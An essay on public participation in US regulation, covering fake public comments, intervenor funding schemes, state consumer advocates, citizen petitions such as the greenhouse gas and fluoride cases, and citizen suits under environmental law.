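The FCC received more than 22 million comments when it reconsidered its net neutrality rules in 2017. In 2021 the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced 8.5 million comments against the rules, mostly by using people's names without their consent. One college student had used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting the rules under invented names. The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017. The fake comments probably did more harm to public trust than to the decision, since they supported both sides and a federal agency is supposed to weigh the reasons in comments rather than the number of comments.

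Fake comments may matter more to a board of politicians, who have reason to care how many voters object. In June 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area, whose board is mostly local elected officials, voted 7 to 5 against rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times later reported that these came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted campaigning. When the regulator's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. But the gas industry had also opposed the rules, and nobody has shown that the comments decided the vote.

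In 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that they use software to group identical comments. It also recommended letting people request the removal of comments falsely submitted in their names. EDGI's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* describes how the EPA already grouped form letters and divided long comments by issue. At least seven federal agencies now use AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues.

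Honest commenters also use AI, which may weaken their comments. Spangher and colleagues prompted language models to suggest changes to proposed rules, and only 18 to 30 percent of the suggestions matched points that people had made. The models' suggestions were general and included fewer citations and less personal experience than people's comments. Most models' output also agreed more with the government than with labour unions. Someone who lets a model write the whole comment may lose the specific detail that gives an agency a reason to change its rule.

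Automated reading of comments could cause a similar problem at the agency. A summary of the main themes could easily have left out the one sentence that the outcome of *Ohio v. EPA* depended on.

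## Who pays: intervenor funding and public advocates

A group that passes the tests for standing and contentions still has to pay for its case. In 1974 opponents of the Vermont Yankee reactor asked the Atomic Energy Commission for $25,000 so they could take part "minimally" in one side issue of the plant's operating licence case. Cohen cites an estimate that fighting a construction permit in full cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. She thought it was practically impossible for a group without a lawyer and expert witnesses to do more than watch. Hansell warned groups to expect bills for depositions, court costs and travel too, sometimes for several years.

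The Carolina Environmental Study Group had no lawyer when it opposed Duke Power's Catawba plant in South Carolina. It agreed to a quick hearing at which it could submit all its material at once in writing, then asked the licensing board to take official notice of articles from technical journals. The board refused because official notice, which lets a tribunal accept a fact without proof, covers only generally accepted facts, and the articles did not meet that test. As a result, the group could not present any of the information it had collected on the effects of radiation, and the board never assessed how strong that evidence was. In its 1974 decision the board blamed a lack of proper legal advice and noted that it had warned the group about this. The group learned from the experience, and by 1978 it was in the Supreme Court challenging the cap on damages from reactor accidents.

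Utilities also pay for lawyers and experts, but they can recover these costs from customers through their rates, as Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues (2026) point out in *Powering Participation*. Customers who oppose a utility's project may therefore be helping to pay for its lawyers and experts.

### Why federal agencies rarely pay

Many groups asked the nuclear regulator for money in 1974, and it took two years to decide. In February 1976 the Comptroller General advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it could pay a group whose help it needed to decide a case properly, if the group could not otherwise afford to take part. The NRC declined that November, reasoning that Congress should decide whether to spend public money this way. In 1980 Congress forbade the NRC to spend its appropriation on intervenors' expenses, and in 1992 it made the ban permanent.

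The courts would not make agencies pay either. In *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972), opponents of a high-voltage line in upstate New York asked for their legal and expert costs. A federal appeals court agreed that the Commission had to write its own environmental impact statement, but refused to order payment. In 1977 the full court held that the Commission could not pay them even voluntarily, because Congress had not authorized it to.

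In the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, Congress let the Federal Trade Commission pay the costs of people who took part in its rulemakings on unfair business practices, up to $1 million a year in total. Recipients had to be unable to afford the work themselves and had to represent an interest that would otherwise go unheard. Businesses complained that most of the money went to groups that agreed with the agency's staff. Congress tightened the rules in 1980, the funding soon ended, and Congress repealed the programme in 1994.

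The Equal Access to Justice Act of 1980 covers many more agencies, but it lets individuals, small businesses and nonprofit groups recover their legal costs only if they defeat the federal government and its position was not "substantially justified". The Act also excludes agency hearings on whether to grant or renew a licence, so it gives reactor opponents nothing for the hearing. They may recover the cost of a successful lawsuit afterwards, but to bring one they must first have been parties to the hearing, at their own expense.

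In Canada, by contrast, the nuclear regulator has run a fund since 2011 to help members of the public and Indigenous groups take part in licensing hearings. An outside committee recommends who should receive money, and nuclear companies cover the cost through the fees they pay the regulator. Ontario's energy regulator also pays intervenors out of charges on utilities, according to Ivey Business School, although the province has no public consumer advocate.

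### Payment for a "substantial contribution"

American states have been more generous than the federal government, at least in disputes about utility bills. A 1978 federal energy law encouraged state utility commissions to pay consumer groups that helped advance certain federal goals. California adopted rules for such payments in 1980 and soon extended them to other cases. It also tried letting consumer groups appeal for donations in utilities' billing envelopes, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that this infringed a utility's right to free speech. By then the state legislature had put the payment scheme into law.

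A group that wants to be paid in California has to go through these steps:

1. Within 30 days of the first conference in the case, it gives notice that it will claim and shows that taking part would cause it significant financial hardship.
2. It takes part in the case and records how many hours it spends on each issue.
3. Within 60 days of the final decision, it files a claim explaining how it made a "substantial contribution".
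4. A judge employed by the commission reviews the claim. The judge can cut it for excessive hours or rates, for repeating another party's work, or for issues on which the group made no real difference.
5. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers.

The state sets no limit on what a group can claim. The Los Angeles Times' *Involvement Pays for Consumer Groups* reports that one consumer group, Toward Utility Rate Normalization, won more than $400,000 in the first two years of awards. A claim for a single case can now exceed that. The CPUC's list of pending claims, *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2025), includes $481,535 for San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, which has long opposed Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant. The claim is for a state case about the plant's continued operation, which the law firm Stoel Rives (2025) identifies by the same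 docket number. The sum is about 19 times what the Vermont Yankee group requested, without adjusting for inflation. The group could not have received anything for opposing the same plant before the NRC.

Mothers for Peace also had to wait for a decision on its claim, which it filed in February 2024. The law gives the commission 75 days, but it had still not decided the claim in July 2025. A state audit found that the commission met that deadline for only 6 percent of claims between 2008 and 2012, and CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) shows claims from the autumn of 2024 still pending on June 1, 2026.

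Delay matters because the group has already spent the money. Some groups told Westbrook and colleagues that they borrowed at 9 or 10 percent, and one took its banker to meet a commissioner to show how the delays were hurting its finances. Suppose a group borrows $120,000 for a case at 10 percent and waits two years to be paid. It owes $24,000 in interest. The commission pays interest on late awards, but at a much lower rate, so the group loses money even if the judge approves every hour. If the judge disallows a quarter of the claim, it loses another $30,000. The scheme therefore works best for groups that already have some money, although it is meant for those with little.

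The "substantial contribution" test keeps customers from paying for useless work, and California's state auditor thought the state applied it rigorously. But a strict version can leave critics unpaid because they disagreed with the regulator. Illinois at first paid only groups whose position its commission adopted, and dropped that condition in 2025. Such a condition gives a group good reason to leave out a sound but unwelcome objection and argue for something the commissioners are already inclined to accept.

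A company can also reduce what its critics are paid by withdrawing its application. AT&T withdrew its application to take over T-Mobile in 2011, before California's utilities commission had ruled on it. The commission still paid the consumer groups. AT&T sued, and in 2016 and 2018 a state appeals court held that the payments had to correspond to particular rulings that the groups had influenced. Opponents who help persuade a company to drop its plan may therefore earn less than if the case had reached a decision.

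### Grants before the hearing

Thirteen states had active schemes by July 2026, when Massachusetts launched its own. Most now offer at least some money before a case ends. The differences in timing and generosity are large:

| State | When a group gets the money | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| California | After the decision | None |
| Idaho | After the decision | $40,000 a case, shared by all intervenors |
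| Connecticut | After the decision, or earlier in cases of hardship | $1.2 million a year, with $100,000 per group in any one case |
| Michigan | As it spends an approved grant | $2.1 million a year |
| Indiana | Within 30 days of sending in receipts | Roughly the yearly income of a trust fund |

Indiana's trust fund came from a settlement with a utility that had abandoned its half-built Marble Hill nuclear plant. Seven more states have a law or rule that allows payment to intervenors, but they have no working scheme. Alaska has received three requests since 1980 and refused them all.

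Michigan's scheme, which dates from 1982, offers the best evidence that such grants save customers money. Utilities pay into a fund that supports the state attorney general's consumer work and grants to outside groups. An independent five-member board chooses the groups, and its members may not have recent ties to a utility. In 2024 the board gave about $2.1 million to five organisations, which took part in 15 cases. In one case, the electric company DTE sought to raise household rates by 13.9 percent and got 6.38 percent.

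The board estimates that its grants saved customers between $142,000 and $152 million per case. These estimates are too high. The board lists the full $19.6 million saving in the DTE case under each of the two groups that worked on it, so adding up the column counts it twice. Utilities may also ask for more than they expect to get, and the commission's own staff would have challenged some of the request. Even so, the two groups received about $162,000 in grants for that case, so the grants would have paid for themselves if the groups were responsible for only 1 percent of the saving.

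Money in advance does not guarantee that new groups will come forward. Maine used to pay after the decision and received no applications. It moved the payment to the start of a case in 2024 and by May 2026 had received one. Westbrook and colleagues, who interviewed regulators and advocates in 11 states, heard repeatedly that the same experienced groups turn up in every case. (Two of the four authors work for the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups with claims pending in California.)

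### A permanent opponent

Another solution is for the government to employ the critic. State legislatures created most of their utility consumer advocates in the 1970s and 1980s, when fuel prices were pushing up electricity bills and many people thought utilities had captured the commissions that regulated them. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) lists 33 states with such an office. The National Council on Electricity Policy (NCEP, 2022) also counts nonprofit advocates, and finds only five states with none and seven with more than one.

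In 15 of the 33 states the governor appoints the head of the office, in seven the attorney general does, and in the rest a legislative committee or someone else does. The money comes from the state budget or a charge on utilities. In 2009 a typical office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. NARUC, the state commissioners' national association, tells new commissioners that an advocate must focus on customers, while a commission has to balance their interests against the utility's.

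The office's automatic place in the hearing may be its most valuable asset. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) explains that commissions could previously admit or exclude consumer groups, and that a group that spent money arguing for admission had less left for the case. A state advocate avoids the disputes over standing that reactor opponents face. It also receives the utility's filings and evidence, and can call its own witnesses and appeal to the courts.

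In 2006 the electric company Commonwealth Edison asked Illinois regulators to let its shareholders earn 11 percent on their investment. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer advocate created under state law, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower return. The regulators' staff recommended 10.19 percent. The regulators did not adopt the expert's figure, but they praised the approach and set the return at 10.045 percent.

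Congress considered a similar office for the whole federal government. It would have argued for consumers before other agencies and taken those agencies to court. President Carter supported it, but the House rejected it 227 to 189 in February 1978. Business groups had lobbied hard against an agency that could intervene almost anywhere, and many members did not want another bureaucracy when voters were complaining about the size of government. The state offices had a narrower job, and every household could see the charges they were fighting over on its monthly bill.

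### Lower profits and slightly lower bills

The effect of these offices is hard to measure because states chose whether to have one. Holburn and Vanden Bergh found that legislatures were more likely to create an advocate when fuel costs rose sharply, and when Democrats controlled the government but doubted they would stay in power. They argue that such politicians wanted to protect consumers from whoever governed next. But a government that cares about consumers may also appoint stricter commissioners, and utilities in that state would then earn less even without an advocate.

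The main measure in these studies is the allowed return on equity, the profit that a commission lets a utility earn on its shareholders' money. In a 2002 paper on rate cases from the 1980s, Holburn and Spiller estimated that an advocate lowered this return by 0.19 to 0.37 percentage points, after accounting for other differences between states.

Fremeth and colleagues used a much longer record of 1,349 major rate cases between 1980 and 2007. By comparing each state with itself over time, which controls for fixed differences between states, they estimated that an advocate lowered the allowed return by 0.45 percentage points. For an average utility with $1.75 billion of shareholders' money, that is $7.9 million a year, several times the budget of a typical advocate's office, but it is only $6.12 a year for an average household.

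Utilities choose when to ask for a rate increase, which complicates the comparison. In any given year, a utility was 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate case if its state had an advocate. If utilities wait until they have a strong case, the returns they win will make advocates look less effective than they are. When Fremeth and colleagues corrected for this, their estimate rose from 0.33 points to 0.45.

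Comparing a state with itself does not help if its politics shifted at about the time it created the office. The study therefore also looked at whether each state had an ombudsman to investigate complaints about government, as another sign of its attitudes. Ombudsmen do not take part in rate cases, so their presence was meant to help predict which states had advocates without directly affecting profits. This version gave a larger effect, 0.83 points, but it is less convincing. States may have ombudsmen because their voters distrust officials and companies, and that distrust could also influence utility commissioners.

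All the estimates point in the same direction, and a reduction of a few tenths of a point is plausible. The study's other main result is less certain. It found that advocates shifted costs from households to businesses, saving an average household $42 a year, but that figure depends on only three states that created an office between 1990 and 2007. The study reported a much bigger shift when it repeated the test using ombudsmen, yet its published coefficients imply almost no shift for an average utility.

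### Florida's bird in the hand

Stephen Littlechild, a British economist, studied how an office with 15 employees gets a utility to give up money, which the statistics cannot show. He looked at Florida, where a committee of the legislature appoints the Public Counsel for a year at a time. One lawyer, Jack Shreve, held the post for more than 25 years. The office had less than a twentieth of the staff of the state's Public Service Commission and about a tenth of its budget.

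Shreve pressed utilities for lower rates and then negotiated a settlement, usually a few days before the hearing, for the commission to approve. According to Littlechild (2006), in *Stipulations, the Consumer Advocate and Utility Regulation in Florida*, more than three quarters of the rate reductions from reviews of utilities' earnings between 1976 and 2002 were in settlements that the Public Counsel had signed. The average reduction was seven times larger with a settlement than without one. That comparison probably overstates the office's effect, because the office had good reason to concentrate on the cases with the most money at stake.

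The better test is what would have happened without the office. Littlechild (2007), in *The Bird in Hand*, tried to work this out for each electricity settlement over two decades. He valued the reductions at more than $3 billion and thought that up to three quarters of this might never have reached customers without the office.

The largest case shows how much judgement went into that figure. By 1998 Florida Power & Light (FPL) was earning more than the commission thought it should. The commission had let the company use the excess three times to write down its assets instead of cutting rates. The Public Counsel objected and asked for a full rate case, and in 1999 the company agreed to cut rates by $350 million a year. It also agreed to share extra revenue with customers, which brought the average yearly benefit to about $423 million.

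Some of the commission's staff wanted to reject the deal. Staff calculations suggested that the company could afford a cut of $515 million to $556 million, so the Public Counsel may have settled for too little. Littlechild replied that the company had not yet had a chance to challenge those numbers, and that the commission had refused to cut rates at all only three months earlier. His argument that customers gained is persuasive, but it is impossible to know whether they could have gained more, because the hearing never took place.

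Settlements also leave some people out. In 2002 the Public Counsel and FPL agreed on another rate cut, of $250 million a year. A hospital association that wanted a $475 million cut refused to sign and appealed. The Public Counsel opposed the appeal, fearing that customers would lose what they had already won. The Florida Supreme Court dismissed the appeal because the association had not asked for a rate case itself and so lacked standing.

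### Paid obstruction, capture and a divided public

Companies often complain that public money rewards people for getting in the way. In 1982 a Department of Energy task force objected that NRC staff "encouraged" intervenors by meeting with them to help write contentions. Hansell answered that construction problems and difficulty raising money caused much of the delay blamed on intervenors.

This dispute is now sharpest over insurance. A ballot measure that California voters passed in 1988 lets groups that challenge insurers' rates claim their costs, under a scheme separate from the one for utilities. Consumer Watchdog, whose founder wrote the measure, has collected more than $11.2 million since 2013 at roughly $650 an hour, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). An insurers' trade association calls the scheme a "cash cow" that rewards delay. The state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo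 Lara, has proposed a clearer definition of a substantial contribution and public reports on what groups do and earn, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026).

Consumer Watchdog (2026) replies that its 2025 cases cost about $1.5 million and saved policyholders $2.35 billion, or 6 cents in costs for every $100 saved, and that the 2025 payments covered work going back to 2021. The savings figure has the same weakness as Michigan's, since the insurance department also reviews these rates. But the insurers' argument is incomplete too. A group paid by the hour may gain from a longer case, but prolonging one is risky if the group has to wait years for the money and may not get all of it. A fixed grant like Michigan's removes the incentive to prolong a case.

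A funded critic may also become too dependent on whoever pays. Some California groups have earned at least 90 percent of their income from these awards. In Wisconsin, where commissioners decide on the payments, advocates told Westbrook and colleagues that environmental groups' chances of being funded had varied with the commissioners' politics. The head of a state office who has to be reappointed every year has a reason not to offend the legislature. Michigan's independent board and Indiana's trust fund, which does not depend on a yearly budget, partly address this problem.

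The hardest objection to answer is that one office cannot speak for a public that disagrees with itself. Households and factories each want the other to pay more of the cost of the grid. In 2002 Holburn and Spiller expected advocates to listen more to well-organised industrial customers, and their evidence from the 1980s supported this. Their later study with Fremeth found that advocates favoured households. Neither result is strong enough to settle the question. Some states employ more than one advocate, and private groups can join a case to argue for pensioners or large users if they have the money.

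A consumer counsel is also a poor substitute for a safety advocate, because the counsel's job is mainly to keep bills down. Someone who lives beside a reactor may want safety equipment that the counsel thinks customers should not have to pay for.

### Who pays for the data centres' power?

Some of these offices' biggest recent cases have involved data centres. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a small city, and the utility may have to build lines and power stations before it opens. If the data centre then uses less power than expected or closes early, other customers could have to pay for what the utility built.

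In Ohio, the state's Consumers' Counsel joined the utility AEP Ohio and the commission's staff in a settlement to prevent this. Technology companies backed a rival proposal with easier terms. In July 2025 the commission approved the settlement, which requires large new data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

Indiana's consumer counselor reached a similar result through a settlement with the utility Indiana Michigan Power, a consumer group and companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The settlement, which regulators approved in February 2025, commits large new customers to long contracts with minimum payments.

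Regulators sometimes impose such terms themselves. In October 2025 California's commission approved an $85.9 million grid connection for a data centre in San Jose. The developer pays up front and the utility refunds the money over time, so the commission tied the refunds to the revenue the data centre actually brings in, according to Energy Central's *CPUC Voting Meeting Results from October 30, 2025* (2025). The Ohio and Indiana offices may therefore deserve only part of the credit for protections that their regulators had their own reasons to want.

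Florida's Public Counsel did much worse in 2025 than Shreve had. FPL wanted to raise its base rates and set special terms for data centres. In August it reached a settlement with many businesses and other groups, but not with the Public Counsel. The office and its allies then filed a competing proposal, which one of their lawyers said would cut the company's $2.5 billion request by nearly half (Ritchie, 2025, *Public counsel, groups opposing Florida rate hike settlement file their own deal*). FPL rejected the proposal, and the commission's chairman dismissed it in September (WUWF, 2025, *'Counter proposal' nixed in FPL rate case*). The commission approved the company's settlement in November. The Public Counsel still had its staff, its budget and its place in the hearing, but the company had found enough other parties to sign a deal without it.

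## Starting a case: petitions and citizen suits

Florida's Public Counsel could oppose FPL's rate increase because FPL had applied for one. People worried about an already licensed plant or an unregulated hazard have no application to oppose, but they can start a case themselves. They can file a citizen petition with an agency, or a citizen suit against a polluter or against an agency that has neglected a duty.

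### Four kinds of petition

Section 553(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act gives any "interested person" the right to petition for a new rule or for the amendment or repeal of an old one. Other laws and regulations add their own versions, which differ a great deal in strength:

| Petition | Who must answer | Deadline | Court review of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 553(e) | The agency that would write the rule | A "reasonable time" | Yes, but very deferential |
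| Nuclear regulator, 10 CFR 2.206 | The director of the responsible NRC office | A "reasonable time" | Almost none |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA's commissioner | 180 days, but a tentative reply is enough | Usually, and deferential |
| Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), section 21 | The head of the EPA | 90 days | A fresh hearing of the evidence, if the petition sought a new rule |

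An agency that refuses a section 553(e) petition has to explain why, at least briefly. In *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected the Agriculture Department's two-sentence explanation for declining to tighten its rules on devices that injure the legs of show horses. A study the department had paid for suggested that the devices did harm. The court sent the question back but did not order a new rule.

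Anyone who wants the NRC to act against a particular nuclear plant can ask it to modify, suspend or revoke the plant's licence, without showing standing or writing a contention that meets the 1989 test. But a petitioner who loses cannot appeal to the commissioners and can rarely get a court to review the decision. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners had asked the FDA to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally defer to an agency's decision not to enforce the law, and appeals courts have applied that reasoning to the NRC.

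The NRC's inspector general reported in 2017 that the agency had issued no orders in response to the 38 petitions it received in fiscal years 2013 to 2016. This suggests that a plant owner has little to fear from a petition, though it does not prove that all 38 failed to change anything. An owner may fix a problem while a petition is pending, as Oyster Creek's owner did after opponents sought a hearing.

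Makers of brand-name drugs often petition the FDA to impose extra conditions on a cheaper generic version, and any delay is worth money to them. Congress therefore gave the FDA 150 days to answer petitions that could hold up a generic drug. Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found in *Citizen Petitions* (2016) that the agency granted only 8 percent of such petitions between 2011 and 2015. That figure reflects who was petitioning and why, so it is a poor guide to the chances of a patient group with a safety concern.

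"Any person" can file a TSCA petition, according to the text of the Act on GovInfo. The petitioner can ask the EPA to require testing of a chemical, limit its use or require information from its makers. If the EPA refuses, it must publish its reasons, and the petitioner has 60 days to sue. Hansen (2024), in *TSCA Section 21 Petition Trends Pre- and Post-Lautenberg*, counted 19 petitions from 2007 to 2015, of which the EPA granted four, or 21 percent. Granting a petition starts a proceeding, which may end without a rule.

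Deadlines produce quick answers. Community and environmental groups asked the EPA on February 11, 2025 to ban hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic gas, from oil refining, and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the agency refused on May 12. Industry uses the same procedure. Trade groups filed a batch of petitions that spring to change Biden-era chemical rules, then withdrew them without explanation, according to Inside EPA's *EPA Closes Out Last Pending TSCA Section 21 Petition Seeking Rule Changes* (2025).

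### From a 1999 petition to the endangerment finding

The most consequential petition of recent decades used the weaker, general right to petition. On October 20, 1999, 19 organisations led by the International Center for Technology Assessment, a small nonprofit in Washington, asked the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. They relied on section 202 of the Clean Air Act, under which the EPA "shall" set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the agency's judgement, contributes to pollution that may endanger public health or welfare.

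The EPA took 15 months to ask for public comment and received more than 50,000 comments. In September 2003 it refused the petition, arguing that the Act gave it no power over climate change. It also argued that using such a power would be unwise, partly because the science was uncertain and regulation might interfere with the President's negotiations with other countries.

Massachusetts, 11 other states and several cities and environmental groups challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. They lost in the D.C. Circuit but won 5–4 in the Supreme Court in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Justice John Paul Stevens first had to decide whether they had standing, which was in question because climate change affects everyone. He found a concrete injury in the coastal land that Massachusetts owned and was losing to the rising sea, and wrote that a state deserved "special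 solicitude" in protecting its territory. He thought it was enough that limits on American cars would slow the sea's rise, even though they would not stop it.

Stevens also explained why a court could review this refusal but not the one in *Heckler*. An agency constantly decides which violators to pursue, and those choices depend on its resources. It refuses to write a rule much less often, and is more likely to do so for legal reasons that a judge can assess. Review would still be "extremely limited". The Court held that greenhouse gases fit the Act's definition of an air pollutant, and that the EPA could decline to regulate them only for reasons connected with the statute, which did not include the President's negotiating position.

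The Court did not order the EPA to find that greenhouse gases were dangerous. EPA staff emailed a draft of that finding to the White House in December 2007, but officials there declined to open the message, the New York Times later reported. The organisations' petition had made the finding legally hard to avoid, but its timing depended on a presidential election. The EPA issued it in December 2009, after a change of President, and the first standards for cars followed in May 2010, ten and a half years after the petition.

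The finding lasted just over 16 years. On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed it together with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). *The Legal Case Against the EPA’s Rescission of the Endangerment Finding* describes the final rule's grounds as legal. The rule did not dispute the climate science. The EPA now reads the Act as not covering greenhouse gases from vehicles, and argues that such expensive regulation would need clear authorisation from Congress. It also considers regulating vehicles futile because doing so would have too little effect on the climate.

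Health and environmental groups, including the American Lung Association, sued on February 18, the day the repeal appeared in the Federal Register. More challengers followed, and the repeal took effect on April 20, as Chemnick's *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts* (2026) reports. The EPA's first ground for the repeal is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's 2007 decision. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) adds that Congress has never rejected the authority the EPA claimed in 2009 and has built on it in later laws. But none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court, and Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) cites analysts who said the dispute was almost certain to reach the Court.

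The challengers also have a procedural argument. In July 2026, about 20 states and several large cities and environmental groups asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the case for 30 days so the EPA could redo part of its analysis. They said the agency had replaced its original futility analysis with a new one, based on data and methods it had never disclosed for comment. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) quotes their motion and dismisses the complaint as trivial.

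If the analysis was new, the complaint is stronger, because the cement makers won on similar grounds in 1973. The complaint still might not save the finding, because the EPA's other grounds for the repeal do not depend on that analysis. Six months after the first suits, the court had set no schedule for arguments on whether the repeal was lawful, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that supports the repeal and blames the challengers for the delay.

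If the courts uphold the repeal only because the EPA adequately explained its decision, a later administration could make the finding again. But if they hold that the Act does not cover these emissions, a new petition would be useless until Congress changed the law.

### Ten years of argument over fluoride

Section 21 of TSCA lets petitioners go before a judge who can hear the evidence afresh and order the agency to begin a rulemaking, an option Massachusetts did not have. Only one petition has won such an order for limits on a chemical. It concerned fluoride, which American water systems have added to drinking water since 1945 to prevent tooth decay.

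In 2016 Food & Water Watch, other groups and several individuals asked the EPA to ban adding fluoride to drinking water because they believed that it harms children's brains. The EPA refused in 2017, and they sued in San Francisco. Judge Edward Chen held a trial, whereas in an ordinary challenge he would have reviewed the agency's record and decided whether its refusal was reasonable. At trial the petitioners had to show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that fluoridation posed an "unreasonable risk".

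After that trial, in 2020, Chen put the case on hold to wait for the federal National Toxicology Program to review the research, and he held a second trial in 2024. The review linked lower IQ in children to water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre, about twice the 0.7 milligrams that the government recommends, but reached no conclusion about the lower level. In September 2024, Chen decided that the gap between the two levels left too little margin for safety and ordered the EPA to start a rulemaking. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water* notes that this was the first time a court had ordered the EPA to begin a rulemaking on controls for a chemical after the agency had refused a TSCA petition.

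The order let the EPA choose a remedy and did not require a ban. The agency could perhaps study the risk further first, according to the same firm's *Federal Court Orders EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water under TSCA*. The Biden administration appealed in January 2025, three days before it left office, and the Trump administration continued the appeal.

On May 21, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled Judge Chen's order in *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) without considering whether fluoride was dangerous. Both sides had eventually asked Chen to decide the case on the evidence from the first trial, but he had refused because he wanted to see the finished review. The appeals court held that a judge should leave the choice of evidence to the parties and that Chen had been "commandeering" the case. It told him to decide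 again using only the first trial's evidence.

In *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA* (E&E News), the petitioners' lawyer, Michael Connett, complained that the judge would have to "travel back in time to August 2020". His complaint is understandable, since the review that Chen relied on most is no longer part of the case. But the EPA's objection was reasonable too. The agency has 90 days to answer a petition, and according to the National Law Review, it argued on appeal that new evidence added year after year would force it to regulate before it had done its own assessment. The appeals court did not decide how much new evidence a petitioner may normally bring.

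Chen must also reconsider standing, which the petition did not require but the lawsuit does. The EPA says the one plaintiff who supports standing lives where the water naturally contains more fluoride than the level Chen found harmful, so an order against adding fluoride might not help her. In August 2026 Justice Elena Kagan gave the petitioners until October 18 to ask for Supreme Court review, according to the Court's docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

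The EPA is therefore under no order to regulate fluoride, ten years after the petition. Few groups could afford a case like this. The petitioners had asked for $9.5 million in legal fees, according to Law360's *Food & Water Watch, Inc. et al v. Environmental Protection Agency*, but the appeals court has since thrown out the ruling in their favor that the claim depended on. The litigation may have had more effect outside court. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025, and the EPA began a new review of fluoride science well ahead of its usual schedule, though the federal research review and a sympathetic health secretary probably contributed to both.

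### How a citizen suit works

A petitioner asks an agency to act, whereas a citizen suit lets someone enforce the law without the agency, which is close to what Sax wanted in 1970. Congress put the first environmental citizen suit provision into section 304 of the Clean Air Act that year and copied it, with changes, into section 505 of the Clean Water Act in 1972. It did not adopt his broad right to a decent environment, so citizens can enforce only specific requirements, such as permit limits.

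Suppose a metal-plating works has a permit to discharge water with up to 1 milligram of zinc per litre, and a group of anglers downstream thinks it is exceeding the limit. Under the Clean Water Act they would go through these steps:

1. They read the company's monitoring reports. Permit holders have to measure their own discharges and send in the results, which are public. In this example the reports show 40 days above the limit.
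2. They send a notice of the violations to the company, the state and the EPA, and wait 60 days.
3. They check whether the state or the EPA has taken the company to court. If either is "diligently prosecuting" a case over the same violations, the anglers cannot bring their own, though they can join one in federal court.
4. They sue in federal court. At least one of them needs standing, and they must allege in good faith that the violations are continuing.
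5. If they win, the judge can order the company to comply and fine it up to about $68,000 a day for each violation, or roughly $2.7 million for the 40 days. Judges usually set a lower figure after considering how serious the violations were and what the company saved by them.
6. The company pays the fine to the U.S. Treasury. The anglers receive nothing for themselves, but the judge can make the company pay their lawyers and experts.

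The 60-day waiting period gives the company time to comply and the government time to take over enforcement. A company can also use it to arrange a more lenient suit by the government. In *Laidlaw*, the mercury case, the company's own lawyer drafted the state's complaint against it and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 just before the period ended. The trial judge held that this was not diligent prosecution and let the residents' suit continue.

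The Clean Air Act's version is similar, but since 1990 it has also allowed suits over past violations if the company repeated them. It also lets a judge direct up to $100,000 of a penalty to a local project that benefits public health or the environment. TSCA allows citizen suits too, with the same 60-day notice and the same bar. The Atomic Energy Act does not, so neighbours who think a reactor is breaking its licence have to rely on the NRC's weak petition procedure.

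Outside critics who bring citizen suits can have their legal fees paid, which is better than anything they could get in a licensing hearing. They can recover their costs even if the polluter had a reasonable defence, whereas under the Equal Access to Justice Act the government can avoid paying by proving that its position was substantially justified. But they are paid only after they succeed, which affects which cases lawyers will take.

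### Suing an agency over a deadline

Both Acts also let people sue the EPA for failing to do something the law requires. The plaintiff must identify a duty that is "not discretionary", typically to issue or review a rule by a date Congress set. The judge sets a new deadline, or the EPA agrees to one in a settlement, but there are no penalties. The agency then takes public comment as usual.

Environmentalists obtained most of the EPA's toxic air pollution rules of the 1990s and 2000s in this way, as the rules' many court-ordered deadlines suggest. Businesses complain about "sue and settle", in which a friendly agency supposedly lets an advocacy group write the agency's agenda in private. Congress's auditors examined this complaint in *Impact of Deadline Suits on EPA's Rulemaking Is Limited* (2014) and found that nine of 32 major rules the EPA issued between May 2008 and June 2013 followed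 settlements of deadline suits. None of those settlements dictated the rule's content.

Those auditors had also counted all the environmental cases in which the Justice Department defended the EPA, including challenges to finished rules. There were about 2,500 from 1995 to 2010, or roughly 155 a year. Companies and trade associations brought nearly half of them, compared with about 30 percent brought by local and national environmental groups.

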